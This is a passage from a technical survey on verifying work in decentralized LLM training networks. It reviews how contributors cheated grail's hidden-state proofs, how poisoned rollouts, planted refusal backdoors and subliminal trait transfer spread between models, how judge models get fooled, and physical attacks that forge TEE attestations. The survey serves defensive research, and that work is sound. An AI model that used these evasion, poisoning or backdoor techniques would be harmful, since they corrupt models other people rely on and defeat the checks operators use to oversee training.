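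Baser and colleagues have an interest in showing that a rival is weak, and their own method can also miss changes to the model, because it checks only some of the layers. But their verifier needs no graphics processor, which is an advantage for an open network. In their test, TOPLOC's verifier used 71 gigabytes of graphics memory, far more than a home computer has. If only well-equipped organisations can validate, participants have to trust them.

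### What hidden-state proofs leave out

TOPLOC and the grail proof share a more basic weakness that better calibration can't fix, because they confirm only that the right model produces the recorded hidden states when it reads the submitted text, not that it generated the text. Anyone who has the model can therefore produce a valid record for any text, including a newspaper article. Karvonen and colleagues write that such a record proves "*reconstructability* rather than *generation authenticity*".

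Some grail miners exploited this by writing answers with a smaller model and using the right one only to compute the proof. Others tampered with the opening words, as described earlier. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a provider with a degraded model gains little from such tricks, because it must still run the correct model to produce a valid record. That seems too optimistic when reading costs several times less than writing, since a small model plus one reading pass can still be cheaper than generating the answer honestly. The substitution also matters in training because the model learns from the words the smaller model wrote.

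Singh similarly objects that TOPLOC checks only the prefill stage. This is not quite right about INTELLECT-2, where the records were supposed to come from hidden states computed during generation. But the weakness remains, because the validator cannot tell whether a worker computed them then or afterwards.

### Checks on the words

Networks therefore also examine the tokens in the answer. The validator already has the right model's output for every position, so it can look up the probability that model assigned to each token. Text sampled from the right model consists mostly of tokens it rated as likely, while text from another model contains more tokens with probabilities close to zero.

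Jaghouar and colleagues looked for a second cluster of tokens with probabilities near zero. Templar Research tried several such measures and found most too noisy. It settled mainly on the 10th percentile, which is the probability below which a tenth of the tokens fall, and adds the median in harder cases. It computes these once for the whole answer, to catch a substituted model, and once for the beginning, to catch tampering there. Unusual questions can also produce unlikely words, so grail penalises a miner only when a large share of its sampled rollouts look wrong. A failed hidden-state proof, however, counts against the miner immediately.

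The remaining checks are simpler:

| Check | What the validator does | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| End of text | Confirms that the answer reached the maximum length or ended with a plausible stop token | Cutting answers short to save computing |
| Assigned question | Works out which question the contributor should have answered | Picking easy or already solved questions |
| Reward | Recomputes it in grail; only checks that it is within bounds in INTELLECT-2 | Reporting false scores, if the validator recomputes them |
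| Format | Checks the tokens and the layout of the file | Files that would crash the trainer |

INTELLECT-2 required the model to have given the stop token a probability above 0.1. A small drawback is that the validator will sometimes reject a genuine answer, because a correctly run model can sample a stop token with a lower probability.

Templar says its checks don't formally rule out every subtle manipulation, and it names LOGIC, a method Singh describes, as a possible guide for improving them. With LOGIC, the contributor reports the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, and the verifier recomputes them at about ten random positions. A statistical test then gives a score near 1 if the two sets match. In Singh's trial with a 3-billion-parameter model, the pass mark was 0.95. Machines running the correct model scored above 0.999, while an 8-bit version of it scored 0.150 and a 1-billion-parameter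 model scored 0.006.

These margins are wide, but the dishonest machines in the trial reported the cheaper model's own probabilities. Karvonen and colleagues include both LOGIC and TOPLOC among the methods that can't prove how someone produced the text. Singh acknowledges that a model trained to imitate the right one closely could also be hard to detect.

### Fixing the random choices in advance

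Token-DiFR, the main method that Karvonen and colleagues propose, comes closer to solving this problem. It takes away nearly all of the contributor's freedom to choose words. A model normally samples by giving every possible token a score, adding random noise and picking the token with the highest total:

total = score + T × noise

T is the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. A computer generates the noise from a seed, so two machines with the same seed add the same noise. If the coordinator assigns the seed, the validator can work out which token the contributor should have picked.

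Suppose T is 1, "so" has a score of 2.0 and noise of 0.1, and "then" has a score of 1.5 and noise of 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the right choice is "then". If the contributor's answer has "so", the gap is 0.3, which rounding might explain if such gaps are rare. If it has "banana", with a total of −5.8, the gap is 8.2, which rounding could hardly explain. The validator averages the gaps over many tokens and compares that average with those from machines known to run the right model.

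Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each set-up. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between machines running the correct model. The method identified 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly from 300 tokens, fewer than many reasoning rollouts contain. A subtler change, storing the model's working memory at 8 bits, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The contributor doesn't have to compute or send anything extra.

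The method worked less well with mixed hardware. For the 30-billion-parameter model, honest results from two types of processor varied so much that a temperature of 1.1 could not be told apart from 1.0, at least with simple averaging. Honest results from another program running the same model differed from the reference about as much as results with the 8-bit memory did. A network that lets contributors use any hardware and software, as grail does, would need a limit on how much of this variation to accept.

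I expect a seed check to help training networks more than any other improvement here. INTELLECT-2 already assigned questions from a seed, so assigning the sampling noise from it too would be a modest step. The check would address both kinds of cheating that grail's miners tried, since both relied on submitting tokens that the right model had not chosen.

### Exact repetition and mathematical proof

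Some developers remove the rounding differences. Thinking Machines Lab wrote software that always adds numbers in the same order, whatever else the machine is doing. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model running this software gave identical answers 1,000 times in a row, but its throughput fell by about 61.5%. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a faster approach that generates tokens at normal speed and then replays them in a fixed order before releasing them. *Vosti* (2026) notes that several widely used programs for running models had related modes by September 2026.

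If answers are exactly repeatable, a validator no longer needs a tolerance. *EigenAI* (2026) relies on this and settles disputes by rerunning the model and checking that every bit matches. *IMMACULATE* (2026) calls exact reproduction infeasible and instead verifies that a run stayed within a permitted deviation. Both can be right, because exact repetition works when everyone uses the same processor and software. A permissionless network could require that, but it would lose many of the machines it was set up to attract.

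Cryptography offers a stronger guarantee but requires much more computation. A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier confirm that someone carried out a computation correctly without repeating it. *FlashProve-Next* reports that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary prefill pass in the most efficient full system. These systems also prove a version of the model that uses whole numbers, which can differ from the one people actually run. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the computation by proving only some layers and has completed such a proof for a 70-billion-parameter model, but it does not claim that a proof covering few layers authenticates the whole answer. For rollouts, these proofs don't seem worth the extra computation, because a validator can simply run the model itself.

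### When the check comes after the training

Unlike INTELLECT-2, grail-v0 trained on each window's rollouts while validators were still checking them. A failed check could keep the miner out of later windows, but it could not undo what the model had already learned from the bad batch. To undo that, the coordinator would have to restore an earlier copy of the model and lose everything the model had learned since, including from honest miners.

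The trainer made about three updates per window, so a trusted miner who cheated could affect about three updates before being caught. Templar Research found that learning stayed stable, which is reassuring about accuracy in mathematics. But it's weak evidence against a small planted behaviour, which the model could learn without disturbing the learning curve.

The exposure may have grown since. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a later version of grail that trained 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics and code, using anonymous miners and the same kind of hidden-state proof. Its trainer made up to eight updates per window and kept rollouts from several windows in a store that it drew on repeatedly. It's unclear whether this version still trained on rollouts before validators had checked them. If it did, a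 bad batch could influence the model for longer, unless the trainer removed it as soon as it failed the check.

A coordinator worried about poisoning can hold each batch until its check is complete. The rollouts would then be one window older when the model trained on them, which can make training less stable. Shorter windows would reduce this delay, and Templar hopes to introduce them. Rollouts that validators never sampled would still go unchecked.

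### What a pass proves

If a rollout passes all these checks, the specified model probably generated it in response to the assigned question. The checks rule out most of the ways a contributor could save money or replace the model's text with their own, but they don't show that the rollout is good training data.

Suppose an honest worker runs the right weights on a coding task, and the model's answer passes the tests without solving the problem. The hidden states match, the token probabilities look normal, and the validator recomputes the reward and gets 1, as the worker reported. Training then makes such answers more likely, even though everyone did what the coordinator asked.

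The checks don't work at all for demonstrations and preferences that people write themselves, because there is no specified model to compare them with.

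## Checking a training step by repeating or proving it

Some contributors send weight updates instead of text, as the participants in Covenant-72B did. Updates are harder to check than rollouts because training has no equivalent of the quick reading pass that lets TOPLOC use little compute. A training step runs a batch of examples forward through the model and then works backward to compute the gradient, which is the direction and amount by which each weight should change. A coordinator could confirm the result by repeating the whole step, but one with enough machines to repeat every step would hardly need outside contributors. Practical methods therefore repeat only part of the work, look for suspicious signals, or rely on cryptography or special hardware.

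### Two workers and a referee

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, most of them at Gensyn, describe a method called refereed delegation in *Verde* (2025). The coordinator gives two workers the same training job, with the same starting weights, data and settings. If they return identical weights, the coordinator accepts the result. If the weights differ, a referee with a modest computer works out which worker is wrong.

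The workers began with the same weights and ended with different ones, so there must be a first step at which their results differ. To find it, the referee compares hashes of their checkpoints (saved copies of the model). A hash is a file's short fingerprint, which changes if any part of the file does. Suppose the job has 10,000 steps. The referee asks both workers for the hash after step 5,000. If the hashes match, the first difference is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first half. Each comparison halves the range, so 14 comparisons are enough, because 2¹⁴ (16,384) is more than 10,000.

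Verde sends more hashes at a time because they are small. With 100 hashes per round, one round narrows 10,000 steps to 100, and a second narrows those to one. The workers must re-run the disputed stretch to produce the finer hashes, which adds about 1% to their work. They must also store 100 checkpoints, which takes a few terabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. Storing 20 takes a few hundred gigabytes but raises the extra work to between 5% and 6%.

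Even one training step of a large model is too much for a referee with little computing power to run, so Verde narrows the dispute again, to a single operation such as a matrix multiplication. Each worker sends a hash for every operation in the step, covering its inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first hash that differs. If the workers disagree about which operation belongs there or what its inputs were, the referee can resolve this using the model's published structure and the earlier hashes. It runs the operation only if they report different outputs from the same inputs. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the whole model.

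The referee always accepts the correct result if at least one worker is honest. If all the workers are dishonest and give different answers, the referee exposes all but one of them and accepts that one's wrong result. If they all give the same wrong answer, there is no dispute, so nobody checks it.

Checking a job by having two workers run it has a serious weakness in a permissionless network, because one person can pose as both workers (a Sybil attack). Assigning jobs at random reduces this risk. If an attacker controls 20% of the workers, the chance that two randomly chosen workers both belong to the attacker is about 4%. Adding a third worker lowers the chance that all of them do to about 0.8%, but each extra worker has to repeat the whole job.

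### Making two machines agree exactly

Comparing hashes works only if honest workers get exactly the same numbers. Rounding differences between processors are enough to change a hash completely, so two honest workers could appear to disagree from the first step, and the referee might penalise one of them simply because their hardware differs.

Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps (reproducible operators) to prevent this. Each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of many products. RepOps lets the processor compute different entries in parallel but always adds each entry's products in the same order. This gives the same result on every supported processor but leaves some of the processor's capacity unused.

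On an A100 processor, training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters took 67% longer than usual, and training an adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model took 126% longer. On the older T4, training the smaller model took 374% longer. Since two workers do every job, the total computation on an A100 is about 3.3 times the ordinary amount for the smaller model and 4.5 times for the larger model's adapter.

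The true overhead is probably higher. RepOps, as published in 2025, supports only 32-bit numbers and one graphics processor per worker, whereas developers usually train large models with lower-precision numbers on many processors at once.

### Re-running a sample within a tolerance

*Game of Coding* (2026) notes that disputes can take a long time to settle, and that methods relying on them fail if honest workers get slightly different results. *TAO* (2025) addresses the second problem by giving each operation its own tolerance for rounding differences. Its referee still narrows a dispute to one operation but ignores differences within that tolerance.

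*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies a tolerance to post-training and needs only one worker. The worker trains on a published dataset in a published order, keeps a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and publishes a commitment to all of them. After the commitment is published, a random draw decides which intervals a committee will replay. Committee members start from the worker's checkpoint, run the same 2,000 steps on their own hardware and compare the gradient at their end point with the gradient at the worker's. The gradients may differ by up to three times the largest difference seen in honest runs on different processors.

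In tests on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, the replay caught every instance of four kinds of cheating, including dropping a tenth of the batch and changing one token of the input. Su and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the limit and adds as much harmful gradient as will fit under it. The attacker targeted the model's 100 lowest-confidence correct predictions. The attack changed 86% of them without the check and none with it.

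Testing the finished model is a poor substitute for checking the training step. In another experiment, an attacker altered all ten targeted predictions in Qwen3-4B, yet the model's overall next-token accuracy changed by only 0.024 percentage points.

The checks add 14.3% to the computation when five committee members replay 5% of the intervals. That figure is for training only about 25 million of the model's 4 billion parameters, and it assumes a run of a million steps divided into 500 intervals, 25 of which the committee replays. As with sampled rollouts, a worker who tampers in only one interval escapes detection 95% of the time. One interval has 2,000 steps, and in the experiment with ten predictions, 100 tampered steps were enough to change each one.

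Su and colleagues rely on a deposit to discourage this gamble. They assume that workers want to maximise their income and that most of the committee is honest. A deposit may not deter someone willing to lose it for a good chance of planting a backdoor.

### Re-running only the last layers

*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes Proof-of-Training-Steps, a method that checks steps during training, so the coordinator can stop at the first bad step instead of discovering it at the end. An auditor can check every step or a random sample.

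The auditor receives the weights from before and after the step, along with the batch and settings the trainer declares. It freezes the early layers and recomputes the update for only the last layer or last few layers. This is correct for a single step because the update to the last layers depends on the early layers as they were before the step. It saves time because the backward pass takes about two-thirds of the computation in a training step, and the auditor can stop it after a few layers. In the tests, checking was up to three times faster than training.

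Seddik and colleagues tested four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The trainer declared a clean batch but trained on one that planted a backdoor, such as a trigger that makes the model refuse harmless requests. With 10% of the batch poisoned, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model refused 56% of the requests that contained the trigger, compared with 0.2% after clean training. Checking only the last layer revealed this level of poisoning in most of the models, but it didn't detect poisoning in the Llama model until half the batch was poisoned. Checking a few more layers largely fixed this.

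The method has several limitations:

- The trainer and auditor need identical hardware.
- It suits adapters poorly, because they usually leave the last layer unchanged.
- It becomes less accurate if the trainer takes several steps between checks, since the frozen layers should have been changing too.
- Nobody has shown that it works for reinforcement learning or for larger models.

The method also seems to have a more basic gap, because the auditor never compares the early layers. A trainer who knows this could compute the last layers honestly and alter the early ones directly. Seddik and colleagues tested poisoned batches and hidden extra steps, but not this attack.

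### Watching the signals between layers

In a system like Agora, each machine holds one slice of the model's layers. It receives numbers called activations from the machine before it and passes its own results to the next. Gradients then travel back through the machines. One machine that sends wrong numbers can corrupt the results of every machine after it.

Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, who work at Agora's developer, Pluralis Research, put trusted verifiers between the slices. A verifier doesn't repeat any training. It keeps a running average m of the signals that pass through it, which for activations is

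m_new = 0.9 × m_old + 0.1 × (average signal in this step)

The verifier then measures how far each machine's signal is from the running average in four ways, one of which is the share of numbers with the opposite sign. The limits on these measures adjust to the spread of recent signals that passed. A machine that exceeds a limit 100-fold is banned at once. A machine with smaller violations is normally banned after five, but a long stretch without violations removes one from its record.

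The main tests used a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 128 machines, a quarter of them malicious. When attackers sent zeros in place of activations, the model's loss ended at 11.76 without verification. With verification, it ended at 3.81, about the same as with no attack. SENTINEL's F1 score, which combines the share of accusations that are correct with the share of attackers caught, was above 90% for most types of attack.

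SENTINEL did less well in harder tests. When attackers used a mixture of methods, F1 fell to between 87% and 90%. With a 4-billion-parameter model on 176 machines, F1 was just under 80%, because SENTINEL missed almost a third of the attackers. In one test with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, it caught every machine that sent outdated activations, but only 37.5% of the machines it flagged were attackers, so a network that confiscated deposits on that evidence would mostly punish honest people.

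F1 was zero for some gradient attacks, including one that reversed the gradient's direction. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks too weak to detect do little harm. They prove, under simplified conditions, that such attacks can move the end point of training only by an amount proportional to the detection limit. The losses in their tests support this, but they tested only attacks meant to disrupt training, so the results provide little evidence about backdoors.

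SENTINEL also depends on trusted verifiers, an honest majority in every slice, and honest machines for the first and last slices. It needs a warm-up period with only honest workers, which lasted 1,000 steps in the main tests. All the tests trained models from scratch. Post-training runs can be much shorter (grail's reported run made about 320 updates), so a network would need a quicker way to establish what normal signals look like.

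### Proofs that keep the data hidden

Anyone who repeats a training step needs to see the data. A zero-knowledge proof lets a contributor show that an update is correct without revealing the examples behind it, which would be useful for private data such as a hospital's records. However, Arun and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program itself.

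Training only an adapter makes the problem smaller, since most of the weights don't change. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove the whole training step for an adapter: the forward pass, the backward pass and the update. They tested models with up to 13 billion parameters on one A100 GPU. With one example per batch, the step for the slowest model took 249 seconds to prove, plus 554 seconds for the cryptographic commitments. At that rate, 10,000 examples would take about 93 days. Checking a proof took under four seconds.

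*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) also ties the proof to a declared dataset and policy. Before training, the contributor publishes a commitment to the dataset and hashes of the starting model and the policy. The policy lists the permitted sources, licences and settings, and can set quotas, such as a 5% limit on the share of medical examples used in an epoch (one pass through the data). The proof for each step shows that the batch came from the committed dataset and that the update followed the policy. The system then combines these proofs into one that a laptop can check in about 0.2 seconds.

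Proving a step took 17 to 31 seconds, so 10,000 steps would take two days or more if a server proved them one after another. If each proof covers the full batch of 64 examples, that is roughly a thousand times faster per example than zkLoRA was on a 3-billion-parameter model. The difference is hard to explain because Akgül and colleagues don't give their base model's name or size. For now, Liao and colleagues' figures are a safer guide to proving time.

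These proofs don't require an honest partner or an honest majority, but they replace some of the model's arithmetic with approximations. In Akgül and colleagues' tests, this made the trained model 2% to 3% worse on perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. The quotas also depend on the examples' labels, so the proof will count a medical example as general if someone labels it that way.

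### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a protected area of a processor that runs a program in isolation and encrypts its memory, so even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or alter it. The processor can also sign an attestation, a statement of which program and settings it loaded. A coordinator could send the training program to a stranger's machine and check this signature instead of repeating the work. *PAL*M* (2026) describes a system of this kind for large generative models that runs on Intel processors and Nvidia's H100.

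Running a computation in a trusted execution environment (TEE) adds much less overhead than proving it cryptographically. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that running a language model in a TEE reduced throughput by 1% to 3% with the right configuration, but by 30% to 40% with standard software settings. The overhead for training depends more on how much encrypted data the GPUs exchange. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured an overhead of less than 10% when running a 7-billion-parameter model on an H100, but notes that training moves far more data between the CPU and the GPU.

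But a contributor who owns the machine can take it apart. In 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that uses a small device between the processor and its memory to record the encrypted traffic. SecurityWeek reports that the attack can extract the keys that sign attestations, which then lets an attacker run AI workloads outside Nvidia's protections too. An earlier attack, WireTap, needed less than $1,000 of equipment and 45 minutes, according to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. WireTap's discoverers used it to join a blockchain's test network with a forged attestation.

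*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and a similar attack, Battering RAM, to how current processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an observer can recognise repeated values. Fixing this requires new hardware, and *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for it as unrealistic.

*PAL*M* assumes that nobody physically attacks the hardware. That is reasonable for a data centre with guards and locked cabinets, but not for a machine in an anonymous contributor's home. WireTap's discoverers advised networks not to let just anyone add a trusted machine, which in effect rules out permissionless networks that rely on TEEs alone.

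### How the methods compare

| Method | What it checks | Cost | Largest model tested | Main assumptions | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verde with RepOps | The full result, by settling disputes | About 3.3 to 4.5 times ordinary training on an A100 | 8 billion parameters (adapter) | At least one honest worker; exact arithmetic | Workers who collude; only 32-bit numbers and one graphics processor per worker |
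| OVIG | Random intervals, within a tolerance | 14.3% extra when replaying 5% | 4 billion (part of the weights) | Honest committee majority; honest calibration; deposits | Usually misses tampering in a single interval |
| Proof-of-Training-Steps | The last layers' update | As little as a third of a training step per check | 1.5 billion | Identical hardware; auditor has the batch | Suits adapters poorly; early layers go unchecked |
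| SENTINEL | Signals between slices of the model | Small; ordinary processors can do it | 4 billion | Trusted verifiers; honest majority in each slice; honest warm-up | Weak gradient attacks; some false accusations |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The whole adapter update, and in one system the data policy | Up to 13 minutes per example in zkLoRA | 13 billion (adapter) | Sound cryptography; acceptable approximations | Too slow for most training; quotas rely on correct labels |
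| Trusted hardware | Which program and settings the machine loaded | 1% to 10% when running a model; training varies | 7 billion in the H100 test above | Secure processor and keys | Physical attacks by the machine's owner |

Replaying random intervals currently looks like the most practical choice for a permissionless network, because it tolerates mixed hardware and adds little computation. The coordinator would need to replay much more than 5% if backdoors were a concern. It would also have to choose a committee that one person couldn't fill with false identities.

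### Following a bad recipe correctly

Except for SENTINEL, which looks for unusual signals, these methods compare what a contributor did with a declared recipe, so they cannot show whether the recipe or its data is safe. If the declared dataset included the poisoned batch from Seddik and colleagues' experiment, the model would learn the backdoor and the checks would still pass. Two honest Verde workers would train on the batch and return identical weights. The auditor in Proof-of-Training-Steps would use the same batch and get the same last layers as the contributor. A zero-knowledge proof would confirm that every poisoned example came from the committed dataset, and a TEE would sign for the program that trained on them.

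The checks are most useful when the coordinator chooses the data in advance, because a contributor then can't substitute other examples without being detected. If contributors supply the data, someone still has to examine it or test how the resulting adapter behaves.

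## Screening contributions for content that teaches bad behaviour

A contributor can follow a run's specification exactly and still send harmful material. A mathematics grader usually checks only the final answer, so GRPO also reinforces any false statement or unsafe code in a solution whose answer is correct. Someone therefore has to review the content of the contributions, which is harder than checking a computation because there is no correct output to compare them with.

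### One hostile participant in four

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, measured how much damage one hostile participant could do in this way. Two of the three work at Gensyn, whose RL Swarm has participants learn from one another's answers, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger.

In one experiment, four models with 1.5 billion parameters each trained on school mathematics and simple programming. Three were honest, and an attacker controlled the fourth. All four learned from a shared pool of their answers, with 12 answers to each question. The attacker's answers earned full marks from the grader but contained something unwanted: an irrelevant phrase, false arithmetic, code that loads an outside library, or needless length.

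The honest models picked up all four habits. Within about 40 training steps, nearly all their answers contained the phrase. The false arithmetic reached a success rate of about 90%, the library reached more than 50%, and the padding more than doubled the length of the honest models' answers. Most of the attacks also worked on models with 3 billion parameters, though more slowly.

Hiding the correct answers from participants didn't help against the attack, because an attacker could usually work them out. A penalty for straying from the original model barely slowed the attack and made honest training less effective. Blagoev and colleagues also advise against discarding answers with unusual rewards, because correct answers are unusual early in training and the model needs to learn from them.

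How a network divides up the questions matters more. Even a small share of hostile participants was enough to teach the model bad behaviour when each participant wrote all the answers to its own questions, but a very small share had no effect when everyone wrote some of the answers to every question. INTELLECT-2 apparently used the first, riskier arrangement, since each machine drew its own questions. Spreading each question over several contributors would be a simple precaution, provided they really are different people.

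### Checking how likely the words are

Blagoev and colleagues tested two defences. The one that needs less compute resembles the checks on token probabilities in INTELLECT-2 and grail. Each honest model processes a received answer in a single pass and checks that every token is among the model's 50 most likely tokens at that point.

This check stopped the irrelevant phrase and the outside library, because the model would rarely have written those words. It didn't stop the false arithmetic, probably because a small model's predictions for sums are uncertain enough that a wrong digit is often among its 50 most likely tokens. A stricter limit would not solve this, because honest participants also sampled from the top 50, so the check would start rejecting their answers. The padded answers also passed, because the model had written them.

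The check works only if everyone runs the same model, because in a swarm of different models, an unlikely word may come from a different model. If the models are identical, Blagoev and colleagues suggest combining exactly repeatable arithmetic with a public random seed. That should stop the false arithmetic and the padding too, though they did not test it.

### Asking another model to judge

The second defence has a separate language model read each answer and decide whether it contains anything wrong, irrelevant or malicious. The decision multiplies the ordinary reward:

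r = r_task × r_judge

Both terms are 0 or 1, so a correct answer that the judge rejects earns nothing. The main judge was a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, which had to write a criticism before giving its verdict. Blagoev and colleagues compared it with other versions on two sets of poisoned answers and on the worked solutions that come with the mathematics dataset:

| Judge | Accepted false arithmetic | Accepted irrelevant phrase | Accepted honest solutions |
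|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, criticism first | 1.54% | 3.75% | 74.75% |
| 14 billion, verdict only | 19.44% | 86% | 95% |
| 7 billion, criticism first | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| 32 billion, criticism first | 1.23% | 37% | 96% |

The judge that caught the most poison overall also rejected a quarter of the honest solutions. The largest judge accepted nearly all the honest ones and was the best at spotting false arithmetic, but it let through more than a third of the answers with the phrase. Its criticism often did not mention the phrase. Blagoev and colleagues suspect that larger models focus on the task and ignore irrelevant additions.

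Suppose a network receives 1,000 answers, of which 10 contain the phrase. On average, the main judge would let through fewer than one of the 10 but reject about 250 honest answers. The largest judge would reject only about 40 honest answers but let through almost four poisoned ones. About 96% of the answers the main judge rejected would be honest, so the network could not fairly confiscate a deposit over one rejection. But it could compare contributors' rejection rates. Out of 20 answers, an honest contributor would have about five rejected, while one who always included the phrase would have about 19 rejected. A contributor who poisoned only a few answers would be much harder to tell from an honest one.

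When the judge wrongly rejects a correct answer, the model learns to avoid that answer. If three of 12 answers are correct and the judge rejects one of them, its training score falls from +1.73 to −0.45, the same as a wrong answer's. The coordinator could leave rejected answers out of the group rather than give them zero, but giving them zero may have a benefit. With the judge in place, the honest models never picked up the phrase or the library. They still picked up the false arithmetic for about 50 steps but then unlearned it, probably because training now penalised the poisoned answers.

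These results come from easy conditions. The honest solutions were good reference answers, and a judge may well reject more of the clumsy but honest answers that a model writes during training. The tasks were simple enough for a 14-billion-parameter model to follow, which would not be true of advanced mathematics. None of the attackers tried to deceive the judge. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty graders, reports that judge models sometimes approved a response containing only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B approved such responses 80.6% of the time and GPT-4o approved them 14.6% of the time.

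Using the model being trained as its own judge would save computing power, but it failed when tried. Training rewarded the models for good answers but never for correct rejections, and they ended up accepting everything.

### Harm that a reader cannot see

Neither defence stopped the padded answers. They were correct and relevant, and long reasoning is often useful, so a judge had no reason to reject them. The padding is harmful because whoever runs the finished model pays to generate far more text than necessary.

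Blagoev and colleagues suggest setting a length limit to suit each task. A length penalty in the reward may work better when tasks vary in difficulty. INTELLECT-2's penalty for missing a target length would score a padded answer below a concise correct one, and grail's ranking by reward per token would also tend to exclude padded answers. Neither project seems to have chosen its rule for this purpose.

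Some influences leave no visible trace in the text. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues told a model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* (2026) found the same effect with faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. Training on them raised a model's preference for dolphins by about 19 percentage points, and by 18 even when the text contradicted that preference. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge's scores can also transmit traits.

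Content filters cannot detect a trait that doesn't appear in the content. The evidence that such traits spread is mostly limited to cases where the model that produced the data and the model trained on it are the same, but participants in a training network often do share a model. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model produced each piece of data and testing that model directly. Proofs such as TOPLOC could support such a record for rollouts. When contributors write demonstrations with the help of a private model, the coordinator would have to trust what they say about which model they used.

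### Adapters passed between peers

Some networks exchange adapters, which are harder to screen than answers because nobody can read weights like text. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, studied 16 participants, or nodes, with no central server. Each node trained an adapter on its own data, sent it to three neighbours and averaged it with the three it received. The underlying models had 7 and 8 billion parameters.

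One hostile node planted a hidden refusal in its model, which then turned down any request containing a certain word, even a harmless one. The honest nodes never trained on a poisoned example, but they picked up the refusal through averaging and passed it on. After 24 rounds, the attacker's neighbours refused 48% to 63% of requests containing the word, depending on the model and dataset. The worst-affected honest node in the main experiment reached 78%, compared with about 5% without an attacker. The refusal rate hardly changed for about the first ten rounds, so a test then would have found nothing wrong.

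Their defence, CHORUS, judges an adapter by its behaviour. Each node runs two tests on every adapter it receives.

One test checks how readily the adapter copies a refusal. The node writes a prompt with two ordinary examples and a third in which the assistant refuses a request containing a randomly chosen word. The node then makes a new request containing the same word. A clean adapter usually answers, while a backdoored one tends to copy the refusal. The node repeats this with 30 prompts and flags the adapter if it refuses more than 25% of them. All the nodes that received the same adapter then vote, and a strict majority can reject it. They don't need to know the attacker's word, because the test worked with all six words Biswas and colleagues tried.

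The other test looks for a refusal that the adapter has memorised. The node gives it prompts that contain no refusal and collects phrases that keep recurring in its answers. It shares these with the other receivers, then measures how much more likely each phrase becomes when the prompt includes it as an example:

Δ = average of [ log p(phrase, when shown) − log p(phrase, when not shown) ]

Here log p is the average log-probability per token. Seeing a phrase normally makes a model much more likely to repeat it, but has little effect if the model has already memorised it. The node divides the sender's Δ by its own and rejects the adapter if the result is below 0.1. In one case the node's Δ was 1.07 and the attacker's was −0.08, giving a ratio of −0.07. In the runs that Biswas and colleagues examined, the highest attacker ratio was 0.024 and the lowest honest ratio was 0.110, so the threshold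 separated the two groups perfectly, though the lowest honest ratio was only just above it.

Each test alone missed between 8% and 10% of the attacker's adapters, but together they missed none. The copying test weakens as the backdoor becomes established, while the memory test needs a few rounds to collect phrases. An attacker who trained adapters specifically to pass the copying test eventually succeeded, but the memory test still caught them.

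With CHORUS, the attacker's neighbours refused at most 2.2% of requests containing the word, about the same share as with no backdoor. The nodes wrongly rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters. This is a far better trade-off than the judge model achieved, though CHORUS checks for only one kind of behaviour, while the judge had to check for anything that might be wrong. CHORUS also made the process three to four times slower.

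CHORUS assumes that most of each node's neighbours are honest. If an attacker controlled 20% of a large network and each node had three random neighbours, about 10% of nodes would have mostly hostile neighbours (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). In the tests, at most three of the 16 nodes were attackers, and no honest node had more than one attacker as a neighbour. A permissionless network would have to stop one person from surrounding other nodes with false identities.

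The tests also covered only refusals, and the attacker always taught the same sentence. A hidden refusal is among the milder backdoors. A backdoor that made a model write insecure code or comply with dangerous requests would need a different test, which Biswas and colleagues do not provide.

### Averaging that resists outliers

An older approach, robust averaging, compares updates numerically, without considering what they do. Suppose four contributors want to change a weight by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and a fifth sends 50. The ordinary average is 10.8, so one contributor has decided the result. The median is 1.1, and would stay between 1.0 and 1.1 whatever the fifth contributor sent. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. Krum compares whole updates and selects those closest to the majority (*Bypassing Krum*, 2026).

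These rules can work well against a crude attack. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) tested them on a model that predicts engine wear. A backdoor succeeded 94.9% of the time with ordinary averaging, 49.8% with the median or trimmed mean and 6.4% with Krum. But the test had only four participants, too few for the median and trimmed mean to differ. The result also may not carry over to language models.

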